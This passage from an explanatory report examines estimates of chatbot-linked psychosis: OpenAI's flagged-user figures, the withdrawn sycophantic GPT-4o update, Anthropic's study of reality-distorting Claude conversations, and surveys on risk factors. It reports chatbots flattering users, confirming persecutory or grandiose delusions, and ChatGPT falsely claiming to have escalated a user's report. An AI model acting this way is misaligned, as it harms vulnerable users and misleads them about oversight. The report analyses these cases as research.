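False alarms could also make up a much larger share of the users flagged over a year than of those flagged in a week. If 160,000 users are correctly flagged and 400,000 are false alarms each week, 29% of the people flagged in a single week are ill. If each ill user is flagged for 16 weeks, about 520,000 different ill people will be flagged over the year. If the false alarms involve new people every week, they will affect 20.8 million, and only 2.4% of the people flagged during the year will be ill. Some healthy users, such as novelists, would be flagged repeatedly, so the true percentage for the year would probably be between 2.4% and 29%.

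### Adler's criticism

Changes in the weekly figure could be more informative than its level, but OpenAI published only one value. The next day, Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, complained in an essay in The New York Times (also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*) that the company had left out historical comparisons that would show whether the problem was getting better. He called for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data regularly.

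OpenAI published comparisons over time for ChatGPT's replies, but not for the share of users with signs of illness. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version with an update released on 3 October, and the company estimated that undesirable replies had fallen by 65% to 80%. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI put the improvement in its subtitle, and quotes an earlier warning from Adler that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

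Adler's complaint is fair, though a series of quarterly percentages could mislead too. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change, and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. If it reported 0.05% a year later, using a better classifier, the fall could mean that fewer users were ill or that the new classifier raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI could check by running the new classifier on a sample of conversations from October 2025. If it flagged 0.05% of those users as well, the change of method would explain the entire fall.

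### The GPT-4o update

Historical data would have been especially useful for the spring of 2025. In March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe (*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, The Star, 2025, reprinted from a New York Times investigation).

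OpenAI was then preparing an update to GPT-4o, known inside the company as HH. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, another reprint, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH before the release and reported that it felt off. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in exaggerated language. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to its performance metrics and released the update in late April. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained about the flattery.

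Adler writes in the DT Next essay that OpenAI later admitted it had not tested for sycophancy, although a test would have cost less than $10 in computing power. The staff who tried HH had evidently noticed the problem, but they had only an impression to weigh against the metrics.

OpenAI could have learned more by running the same classifier on conversations from before, during and after the update. Suppose it had flagged 0.07% of weekly users before the release, 0.09% while HH was available and 0.07% after the withdrawal. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, false alarms would largely cancel out when the weeks were compared. With 80% sensitivity, the rise of 0.02 percentage points would correspond to a true rise of 0.025 points, or 250 people per million. Among 100 million users, the classifier would flag about 70,000 in an ordinary week, and chance would usually move that number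 by no more than about 520, far less than the rise of 20,000.

Such a rise would be good evidence that the update affected how people talked to ChatGPT, but not that it made them ill. A flattering chatbot might encourage people who were already delusional to talk longer and reveal more, so the classifier would flag more of their conversations. The update was also available too briefly to show the whole course of an illness. OpenAI would need to follow the same users for several months, ideally comparing people who received the update early with similar people who received it later or not at all.

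HH cannot explain all the delusional conversations of that spring, since the emails to Altman came before its release. Allan Brooks, the Canadian who later joined the Human Line Project, had his delusions in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. This is encouraging evidence that software can detect a severe case, though we can't tell from one case how many others it would miss.

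Brooks also tried to report the problem to ChatGPT. It replied that it would escalate the conversation inside OpenAI and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. Adler describes these claims as false. Other users who believed similar claims may never have sent a real complaint, so OpenAI's complaint records would not include them.

OpenAI was already studying emotional use of ChatGPT before the update. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, appeared on 21 March. The company could probably have produced at least a rough comparison for emotional attachment that year, even if its method for detecting psychosis wasn't ready.

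### What OpenAI has published since

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated figures within six months to a year. As of December 2026, more than a year later, the company does not appear to have published a new estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI's updates have mainly concerned ChatGPT's replies. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, mentions 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), from September, presents a test for assessing replies, which more than 80 mental health experts helped to develop. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then.

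Independent testers have also concentrated on chatbots' replies. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but sometimes still responded poorly to less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

If OpenAI publishes a new figure, changes in its user base will affect the comparison. Suppose 0.04% of the 200 million people who joined after October 2025 show signs of psychosis or mania, while the share among existing users stays at 0.07%. The overall share would fall to 0.064%, even though the number of people with signs would rise from 560,000 to 640,000. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the user base is becoming more global and diverse, and that people use ChatGPT more often over time. More frequent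 use could push the share up, because each additional message is another one the classifier could wrongly flag.

A change in detection could have a larger effect. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that keeps short notes about earlier signs of danger, so that ChatGPT can recognise risks that emerge across several conversations. The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. If OpenAI used such notes to estimate how many users were suicidal, it might find people the 2025 method missed, and the percentage would rise even if no more users were in danger.

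OpenAI has begun to publish some information about heavy use. Its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, put their average time on ChatGPT at less than 15 minutes a day, and the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that fewer than 2% had used it for more than three hours continuously. A study of psychosis would most need to follow that small group, and the average gives almost no information about it.

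## Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations

OpenAI's figures count users who show signs of illness, while Anthropic has studied how often replies from its chatbot, Claude, could lead people to believe false things. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It found that 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and that 0.048% showed signs that a false belief had taken hold or grown stronger.

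The study measures exposure to misleading replies, and nobody knows how many of these users became psychotic.

The researchers studied "disempowerment", by which they mean holding inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values. They weren't studying psychosis in particular, and of these three, only inaccurate beliefs are closely related to delusions.

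### Studying chats without reading them

The method builds on Clio, a tool Anthropic developed to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions whose numbers are similar. A second model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. (These protections carry no mathematical guarantee, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, got a local copy of Clio to reveal medical details from made-up chats.)

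Clio is good at sorting conversations by topic. Tamkin's team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. Guessing would have got 5% right. Accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful or unethical subjects. However, the team warns that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, because it shows only patterns that many conversations share.

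Sharma's team therefore added two steps before the grouping, which gave them four stages in all:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests for help with code. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. If it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had taken effect.
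3. Opus described what Claude and the user had done in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

Three of the seven scales measure distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four cover circumstances that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

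| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

### What counts as severe

A mild rating for beliefs about reality means Claude flattered the user or let a small error pass. A moderate rating means it supported a questionable belief or failed to correct a serious misunderstanding. A severe rating means it confirmed a delusional belief or gave fabricated information.

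The 0.076% therefore covers more than delusions, since a user can be badly mistaken without being ill. According to Anthropic, a conversation was severe if a user with vague symptoms suspected a rare disease and Claude confirmed it without caveats. Another example, from the rating instructions, is a user who wants to invest his life savings in Bitcoin according to the phases of the moon.

Opus rated about 7,200 conversations as moderate or severe for reality distortion. Claude rarely fabricated information outright in these conversations. Most often, it flattered users by agreeing with something they already believed. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In one group of moderate conversations, Claude treated glances, emoji and the timing of text messages as proof that somebody was in love with the user. Hopeful misreadings like these are usually not delusions.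 The severe conversations may have a different mix of subjects, but the study doesn't report their subjects separately.

Opus also had no way to check many users' claims. Its instructions were to rely on its judgment of expert opinion, which works for claims about vaccines but not for a woman's claim that her former partner is following her. Some users who described being stalked may have been telling the truth.

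### Persecution, prophets and breakthroughs

The group summaries are the study's best evidence that Claude sometimes encouraged beliefs like those in the clinical cases. In one severe group, users described surveillance or persecution by relatives, colleagues, criminals or intelligence services. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations typically lasted 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and the users' theories grew over the course of them. Claude rarely or inconsistently questioned the theories or suggested professional help.

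In another severe group, users said they were prophets, shamans or God, and Claude agreed. In a similar group, users claimed to be time travellers or "Galactic Commanders". Some of them cited other chatbots' answers as further evidence, so Claude could have been reinforcing beliefs that had developed elsewhere.

The severe category probably leaves out some users with serious delusions. Opus gave a moderate rating to a group of conversations in which Claude praised users' supposed breakthroughs in physics, mathematics and cryptography. Allan Brooks, the Canadian who thought his equation could bring down the financial system, might well have belonged in that group. Other users believed they were awakening Claude's consciousness. The study describes them under severe attachment, though their conversations could also have received a high rating for reality distortion.

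The study doesn't give the number of conversations in the persecution group. The 7,200 moderate and severe conversations formed 132 groups, an average of 55 each. If the persecution group was average in size, it made up about one in 27,000 of all conversations, compared with one in 1,300 for the whole severe category. Other groups may have contained similar conversations.

A model wrote the phrases in the summaries as illustrations, and they are not exact quotations. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the summaries did not always match the underlying conversations. The summaries are good evidence that these patterns exist, but weak evidence of how extreme a typical conversation was.

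### Signs that a false belief took hold

The 0.048% corresponds to about 720 conversations. Opus looked for signs of an effect in moderate conversations as well as severe ones, so these 720 are not a subset of the severe conversations, and dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not show that 63% of severe distortions had an effect.

A case counted only if the user held a false or unfounded belief and clearly showed that the conversation had created or strengthened it. For example, the user might say "you've opened my eyes" or report acting on the belief. Some users ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

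The rules explicitly include people who were already delusional. One example is a user who believes he is under surveillance and thanks Claude for confirming that he isn't crazy. Claude may have made his illness worse, but he isn't a new case.

Sharma and colleagues consider 0.048% a likely lower bound, because many users would never tell Claude that they had acted on what it said. But false alarms could make the figure too high. The team refined the instructions until Opus's answers matched their own judgment, using only a handful of positive examples. That is too few to rule out that Opus wrongly flagged one in 20 of the moderate and severe conversations where there was no effect, in which case almost half of the 720 would be false alarms.

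### Misleading replies and signs of illness

A conversation could count in OpenAI's estimate but not in Anthropic's, or the other way round. Suppose a man with schizophrenia writes that his neighbours are reading his thoughts, and the chatbot gently disagrees and suggests that he call his doctor. OpenAI's classifier should flag him, but Opus should rate the potential for reality distortion as none, because the chatbot did nothing to strengthen his belief. Suppose instead that a healthy woman asks why her sister hasn't called, and the chatbot tells her it is "100% certain" that her sister is a narcissist. Opus might give a moderate or even severe rating, but OpenAI's classifier shouldn't flag her, because she has shown no sign of psychosis.

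Anthropic's figure could therefore fall by half if Claude became better at disagreeing with users, even if just as many people with psychosis used Claude. This makes the figure useful for judging a chatbot's safety, but it cannot be added to OpenAI's figure or used to check whether OpenAI's is accurate.

The vulnerability scale comes closer to measuring illness. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, a very broad category that includes active eating disorders, ongoing physical abuse, and suicidal thoughts even if the user has no intention of acting on them. Under the instructions, people under 18 also get a rating about one level higher than adults in the same situation. The figure doesn't show how many of these users had psychosis or mania.

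Conversations with more vulnerable users were more likely to have moderate or severe potential for distortion. This could mean that Claude agrees too readily with people in distress, or that they ask for reassurance more often. One rating may also have influenced the other, since the same model judged both the user's vulnerability and Claude's replies from the same text.

### From conversations to people

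Suppose 10,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a week. If 0.076% of the 100,000 conversations are severe, that is 76 conversations. If 76 different people had one each, they would be 0.76% of users. But if the people affected had one every day, there would be only about 11 of them, or 0.11% of users. The formula is

share of users affected = share of conversations × conversations per user / severe conversations per affected user

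The table applies it to other levels of use.

| Conversations per user per week | Users affected, if each has one severe conversation | Users affected, if each has one every day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.76% | 0.11% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 0.33% |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 70, even though they use the same conversation rate. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which result is closest to the truth, because the study does not report the average number of conversations per user or how many people had the severe ones. The number of conversations also depends on how people organise their chats, since someone who starts a new one every morning has seven in a week, while someone who keeps the same one going has one.

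Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to studying single conversations. But Clio already checks how many accounts each group of conversations comes from, and when Anthropic uses it to investigate abuse, authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic could probably count how many users had severe conversations without anyone reading a chat. It would need to sample users and include all their conversations, because a random sample of conversations misses most of what any one person wrote.

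The researchers also calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. Even a small percentage can therefore amount to many conversations, but 76,000 isn't an estimate of people harmed. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot has the same rate of severe conversations as Claude, although the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between companies.

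Such variation arises partly because people use chatbots for different things. About 40% of Claude's conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If none of the severe reality distortion came from the programming conversations, removing them would raise the overall rate from 0.076% to about 0.13%. A chatbot that people use mainly for company could have a much higher rate even if it gave the same answers as Claude.

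Looking at one conversation at a time also hides how a belief develops. If a man asks in 30 short chats whether his colleagues are following him, each chat might be rated mild, although the whole series would worry a psychiatrist. If another user begins with a fully formed theory, his conversation may not show whether Claude, another chatbot or an illness produced it. It also can't show whether he was in hospital a month later.

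### How far to trust the ratings

To check Opus, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating in 260 cases (74%) and was one level away in another 77, so over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the person's.

Rating errors of one level can greatly distort the count in a rare top category, because the category below it is much larger. Suppose that 4,500 conversations in a million really have moderate potential for reality distortion, and Opus rates a tenth of them as severe. Those 450 conversations would make up more than half of the roughly 770 per million that the study found to be severe, and the true rate would be closer to one in 3,100 than one in 1,300. All of these errors would still count as within one level. Severe conversations rated as moderate would offset some of them.

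The test is too small to show how often this happens. The team included extra conversations that seemed severe, which was sensible because a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none. But the share of correct ratings in such a set doesn't apply directly to ordinary conversations. Only one person rated the conversations, so it is also unclear how often two people would agree.

When one Claude model rates another's conversations, it may also share the other model's errors. If both would rate the same dubious claim as plausible, the rater won't flag the chatbot's failure to challenge it.

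The team tested the screening stage on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. Haiku discarded 11.7% of the conversations that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion. If Haiku discarded the same share of severe conversations in the main sample, the true rate would be 0.086% instead of 0.076%. This error is small compared with the possible errors in Opus's ratings.

### The rise during 2025

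Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply from about June 2025. Signs that a false belief had taken hold appeared in about 1% of the rated conversations in August 2025 and then became less common.

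That peak is about 20 times the rate in the December sample. Part of the difference could be a real change between August and December, but people who rate conversations are also unusual and may be especially likely to rate ones that moved or upset them.

Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause of the rise. It began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but its gradual continuation over the following months doesn't suggest that the new models alone were responsible. Users discussed personal subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Signs of vulnerability increased too, perhaps because people had become more comfortable confiding in Claude or because different people were leaving feedback.

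The researchers also suggest that as Claude improved, fewer users complained about simple failures such as broken code, so other conversations made up a larger share of the feedback. The share of thumbs-down ratings fell from 24% in October 2024 to 16% a year later. But if the number of thumbs-up ratings stayed the same, losing those complaints would raise the share of every other kind of conversation by only about 11%, which seems too little to explain a sharp increase by itself.

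User complaints would have been a poor warning of the problem. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Anthropic notes that ratings fell below average only when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgment, and they often regretted doing so.

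A random sample drawn every month would give a more reliable trend, because it would not depend on which users chose to leave feedback. The team has published its rating instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own chatbots.

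## Who is more at risk

Company data include almost nothing about users' medical histories, so they can't show which users are most likely to become ill. The main evidence comes from a survey of young adults, collections of cases, and a few studies that followed people over time.

### A survey of 952 young Americans

In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) asked Americans aged 18 to 25 about both their chatbot use and any psychotic symptoms. They recruited participants in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After removing incomplete and careless answers, they had 952 participants, 846 of whom had used generative AI.

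They measured risk with the brief Prodromal Questionnaire, which asks about 21 unusual experiences and how distressing each one is. They counted a distress score of 20 or more as elevated risk, and 267 participants (28%) scored that high. Such a score means only that a clinician should assess the person further. In the Ontario records, about 1.3% of people born in the early 1990s had a diagnosed psychotic disorder by age 30. If the rate were the same among these American participants, fewer than one in 20 of the high scorers would have a diagnosis by that age, even if everyone who was diagnosed had scored 20 or more.

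High scorers were no more likely than others to have tried AI (90% against 88%). The differences appeared in how they used it.

| AI users who | Low risk (605 people) | Elevated risk (241 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Usually spend more than 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Consider an AI system a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% |
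| Consider an AI system a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% |
| Consider an AI system a romantic partner | 2.6% | 6.6% |

The difference in session length is small enough to be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists long use as a difference between the groups. Of the reasons for using AI, emotional support had the strongest correlation with symptoms, at 0.33 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.23 for dating and sexuality, and about 0.15 for both automating tasks and learning.

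Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements describing delusion-like experiences with AI. Depending on the statement, 13% to 31% of the elevated-risk group agreed, compared with 3% to 15% of the low-risk group. For example, 17.0% of the elevated-risk group and 3.1% of the low-risk group said that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, and 17.8% and 3.6%, respectively, said they had discovered hidden truths about the world through it.

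These percentages don't measure how common delusions are. The statement that most participants agreed with, that AI is basically an attempt by powerful people to control the world, is a political opinion that many healthy people hold. In the low-risk group, 6.9% agreed that AI helped them make sense of secret messages meant only for them. Actually believing this would be a worrying symptom, but 6.9% is far too high for most of these answers to reflect one. Some participants probably misread the statement or agreed without much thought. People who tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content would also score higher on both scales, which could inflate the correlation of 0.40 between symptoms and delusion-like experiences. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their measures may overlap.

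### Which came first

Buck and Maheux say that symptoms could lead to AI use, AI use could lead to symptoms, or something else could cause both. A single survey can't separate these explanations, as two imaginary groups of 1,000 users show.

In the first group, 200 people become heavy users for reasons unrelated to their health. Symptoms would normally affect 20% of people, but heavy use doubles this to 40%, so 80 heavy users and 160 light users have symptoms. In the second group, chatbots have no effect on symptoms. Symptoms already affect 240 people, and a third of them become heavy users, compared with about 16% of the rest. Again, 80 heavy users and 160 light users have symptoms. A survey would find identical numbers in both groups, although chatbots caused symptoms in 40 people in the first group and nobody in the second.

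A third factor could produce a similar pattern. If sleep loss tripled the risk of symptoms and affected 60% of heavy users but only 20% of other users, heavy users would have about 1.6 times the other users' risk even if chatting had no effect on symptoms.

Studies that question the same people repeatedly can at least show what changed first. In the most relevant one, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) surveyed people twice and found that "generative artificial intelligence addiction" was associated with later psychotic-like experiences. This is better evidence than a single survey, but people in an early phase of illness might start using AI compulsively before they report any such experiences. The chatbot use would then come first in the data even though the illness had caused it.

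*A bidirectional association between psychotic‐like experiences and problematic Internet use* followed 27,260 Chinese adolescents from December 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and found a link in both directions. If chatbots resemble the rest of the internet in this respect, both explanations of the American survey could be partly right.

Loneliness may work in a similar way. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more in this way tended to feel more isolated afterwards. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people also tended to use chatbots more later, but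 the study found no link in the other direction. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory, and they did not study psychosis.

Random assignment would deal with reverse causation, but existing trials have mostly measured loneliness and social life, and some lack a suitable comparison. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that in one earlier trial, people who spent longer with a chatbot were lonelier, but every group used one. Participants also chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led some of them to chat more.

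As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked chatbot use among patients at clinical high risk, meaning people who showed early signs of psychosis in an interview with a clinician. Such a study could be fairly small. If 25% of the heavy chatbot users and 15% of the other patients became psychotic within two years, about 250 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

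### From the share of cases to the risk

Without such studies, people often infer who is at risk from descriptions of known cases. In the 185 accounts collected by the Human Line Project, 11 people (5.9%) had a previous psychotic disorder. This percentage is the share of cases with that history. It doesn't show that previous psychosis hardly matters, or that a patient with a history of psychosis has a 5.9% chance of a breakdown. To find the risk, researchers also need to know how many users have the same history and stay well.

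About one person in ten is left-handed. If a tenth of the cases were left-handed too, left-handed users would be at no greater risk than anyone else. But far fewer than 5.9% of people have had psychosis, so a share of 5.9% means that they are over-represented. The formula is

relative risk = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

where s is the share of cases with the risk factor and p is the share of all users with it.

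The table applies this to ten million users, of whom 1% have had psychosis before, and assumes 1,000 chatbot-linked breakdowns a year. The first column of results uses the share from the 185 accounts. The second uses Scott Alexander's survey for Astral Codex Ten, in which 19 of the 60 people described (32%) already had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder.

| | 5.9% of cases | 19 of 60 cases |
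|---|---|---|
| Cases among the 100,000 users with previous psychosis | 59 | 317 |
| Their yearly risk | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 315 |
| Cases among the other 9.9 million users | 941 | 683 |
| Their yearly risk | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 14,500 |
| Relative risk | 6 | 46 |

The relative risk is more than seven times as high when calculated from Alexander's survey as from the accounts. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 3 to 11 for the accounts and about 27 to 78 for the survey. The two projects found their cases in different ways and asked different questions about them.

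One difference is that the Human Line Project's form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among the people who wrote about themselves, eight of 95 had a previous psychotic disorder, which gives a relative risk of 9. Alexander's group is also broader, because it includes everyone with bipolar disorder, many of whom have never been psychotic. If 3% of users have had one of the illnesses he counted, his estimate of the relative risk falls from 46 to 15. Together, these changes shrink the gap between the two estimates from more than sevenfold to less than twofold.

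A group can also make up a large share of cases even if its relative risk is modest. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 54.7% had a previous psychiatric diagnosis of some kind. If 30% of comparable users have one, the relative risk is about 3, even though 54.7% is about nine times 5.9%.

None of these ratios measures how much chatbots add to anyone's risk, because people who have been psychotic often relapse without using one. Suppose that chatbots had no effect, that 10% of the 100,000 users with previous psychosis relapsed each year, and that the other 9.9 million users had first episodes at the average rate of 26.6 per 100,000. There would be 10,000 relapses and about 2,600 first episodes a year. If the reported cases were a random sample of these episodes, 79% would involve people with previous psychosis, a far higher share than in either collection.

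One explanation is that families blame a relapse on the earlier illness and don't think to report it as a chatbot case. Another is that chatbots contribute to breakdowns in people who have never been psychotic. The comparison is rough because the accounts also include people with anxiety, compulsive use and other problems.

### What this means for warnings

In the 185 accounts, 94% of people had no recorded history of psychosis. A warning that reached only diagnosed patients would therefore prevent at most 6% of such cases, or 32% using Alexander's figures, even if it always worked. A small group at high risk can account for few of the cases because there are so many more people outside it.

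Warning patients is still worthwhile. If psychiatrists warned all 100,000 users in the table with a history of psychosis, and this halved their risk, it would prevent about 30 cases a year using the first set of figures (one for every 3,400 patients warned) and 158 using the second (one for every 630). Halving the risk for the other 9.9 million users would prevent more cases, 470 or 340, but only one for every 21,000 or 29,000 people, and few warnings could reach that many people effectively. Changes to the chatbot, such as making it less likely to endorse a delusion, would protect both groups without anyone having to identify vulnerable users.

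A warning that mentions only diagnosed patients could also reassure other people too much. Someone early in a first episode of psychosis usually has not been diagnosed with it and may not feel ill.

Warning everyone with a high score on a symptom questionnaire would reach more of these people, but Buck and Maheux's threshold would include 28% of young adults. Frequency of use alone is no better a test, since 60 of the 113 people who used chatbots several times a day were in the low-risk group.

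### The evidence for each risk factor

Most proposed risk factors come from descriptions of people who became ill. The table shows what other evidence exists for each one.

| Factor | Evidence beyond individual cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Previous psychosis or bipolar disorder | More common in collected cases than in the population | These patients often relapse without chatbots |
| Youth | First episodes and AI use are both common among young adults | This overlap would produce coincidental cases |
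| Sleep loss | Known to worsen psychosis, but no study of chatbot users | It can be a cause, a result or an early symptom |
| Drugs | Known to cause psychosis, but no study of chatbot users | The drugs alone may explain the illness |
| Bereavement | None | It may only supply the content of delusions |
| Isolation | One study found links in both directions with social chatbot use | The study measured loneliness, not psychosis |
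| Long or intense use | Linked with symptoms in surveys | Illness may increase use |

The evidence is strongest that previous psychosis or bipolar disorder raises the risk, because people with such a history are over-represented among the cases under any plausible assumption about how common these illnesses are. Individual cases also suggest that a chatbot can harm people with a diagnosis by leading them to doubt it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a woman with well-controlled schizophrenia who, according to a relative, stopped her medication after a chatbot told her she "wasn't actually schizophrenic". Bipolar disorder may matter as much as schizophrenia. In the Tennessee records described in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, each was the main diagnosis of seven of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened.

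The main argument that young people are more at risk is that the early phase of schizophrenia-type illness usually falls at the ages when people use AI most, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out. That is a good reason to study young people, but it doesn't show that chatbots affect them more. Only 13 of the 185 people in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* were under 18, and about three-quarters of those with a known age were 27 or older. In South London, by contrast, people aged 18 to 24 made up a third of all first-episode patients. The chatbot accounts give no sign that young people are especially susceptible, although teenagers may be less likely to find or fill in the form used to collect them.

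Age can also make other traits look important. Diel and colleagues found that German psychotherapy patients with eating disorders were more likely than other patients to have used chatbots for their mental health, but the difference shrank after they adjusted for age. They didn't compare patients with psychosis.

Sleep loss is a plausible link between chatbot use and illness. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, the psychiatrist Keith Sakata mentions research showing that disrupted sleep and alcohol can worsen psychosis. Several of the best-documented patients had barely slept, including the man who had taken psilocybin, the 13-year-old girl Aquilina described, and Ms. A. *Lost in Delusion* describes a severely sleep-deprived 30-year-old autistic man who exchanged more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes.

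Sleep loss appears in only 29 of the 185 accounts (16%), but the form for relatives and friends had no question about it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* suggests that disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and compulsive use may all come before a more serious breakdown.

Researchers can avoid attributing the effects of insomnia to the chatbot by comparing people who sleep equally badly. But if the chatbot keeps people awake and the lost sleep makes them ill, this comparison will miss part of the harm. To avoid both errors, researchers would need to know how each person slept before the heavy use began.

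The only evidence that drugs make chatbots more dangerous comes from individual cases. Shah and Morrin described a man who had taken enough drugs to explain his mania without a chatbot. Some of the people in Alexander's survey had used drugs, but he didn't publish a separate count of them. In Tennessee, one of the 28 patients had a main diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis, and so did one of the 17 whose chatbot use was neutral. These numbers are too small to show a difference.

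The evidence for bereavement as a risk factor also comes only from case reports. Ms. A had lost her brother and the man who took psilocybin was grieving for a parent, but many healthy chatbot users have lost someone too. Ms. A's grief clearly influenced the content of her delusions, but it is unknown whether it made her more likely to become psychotic.

Isolation appeared in 84% of accounts from relatives and friends but only 31% of first-hand accounts. The form asked relatives and friends whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, so their answers mostly describe a change that came with the chatbot use or the illness. They don't show that people who were already isolated were at higher risk. Folk and Dunn's study is better evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, but nobody has followed such people to see how many become psychotic.

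Raters found intensive use in 42 of the 185 accounts. They defined it as chatting for most waking hours, or in repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. Buck and Maheux's survey can't show whether sessions this long are dangerous, because its top category for session length began at 30 minutes. Only 64 of the accounts gave the length of time people had used chatbots. The median was 12 months, but many healthy users had started just as long ago.

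Several of these factors often occur in the same person, as they did in Shah and Morrin's patient, so single cases can't separate their effects. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, argue that researchers should study AI as one of many interacting genetic and environmental influences. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy. Their proposal fits the published cases, but testing it requires studying people with each combination of factors, including many who stayed well.

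The risk factors for suicidal crises may differ. Chatbots may also help some of the people at greatest risk, so a trait that is common among users who die by suicide could also be common among users who benefit. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research in which suicidal users valued chatbots for emotional connection, and a small proportion of users said an AI companion had prevented a suicide attempt. It also warns that users feeling helped doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe, and calls for studies that follow high-risk adolescents and measure whether chatbot use delays treatment.

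### What "no psychiatric history" means

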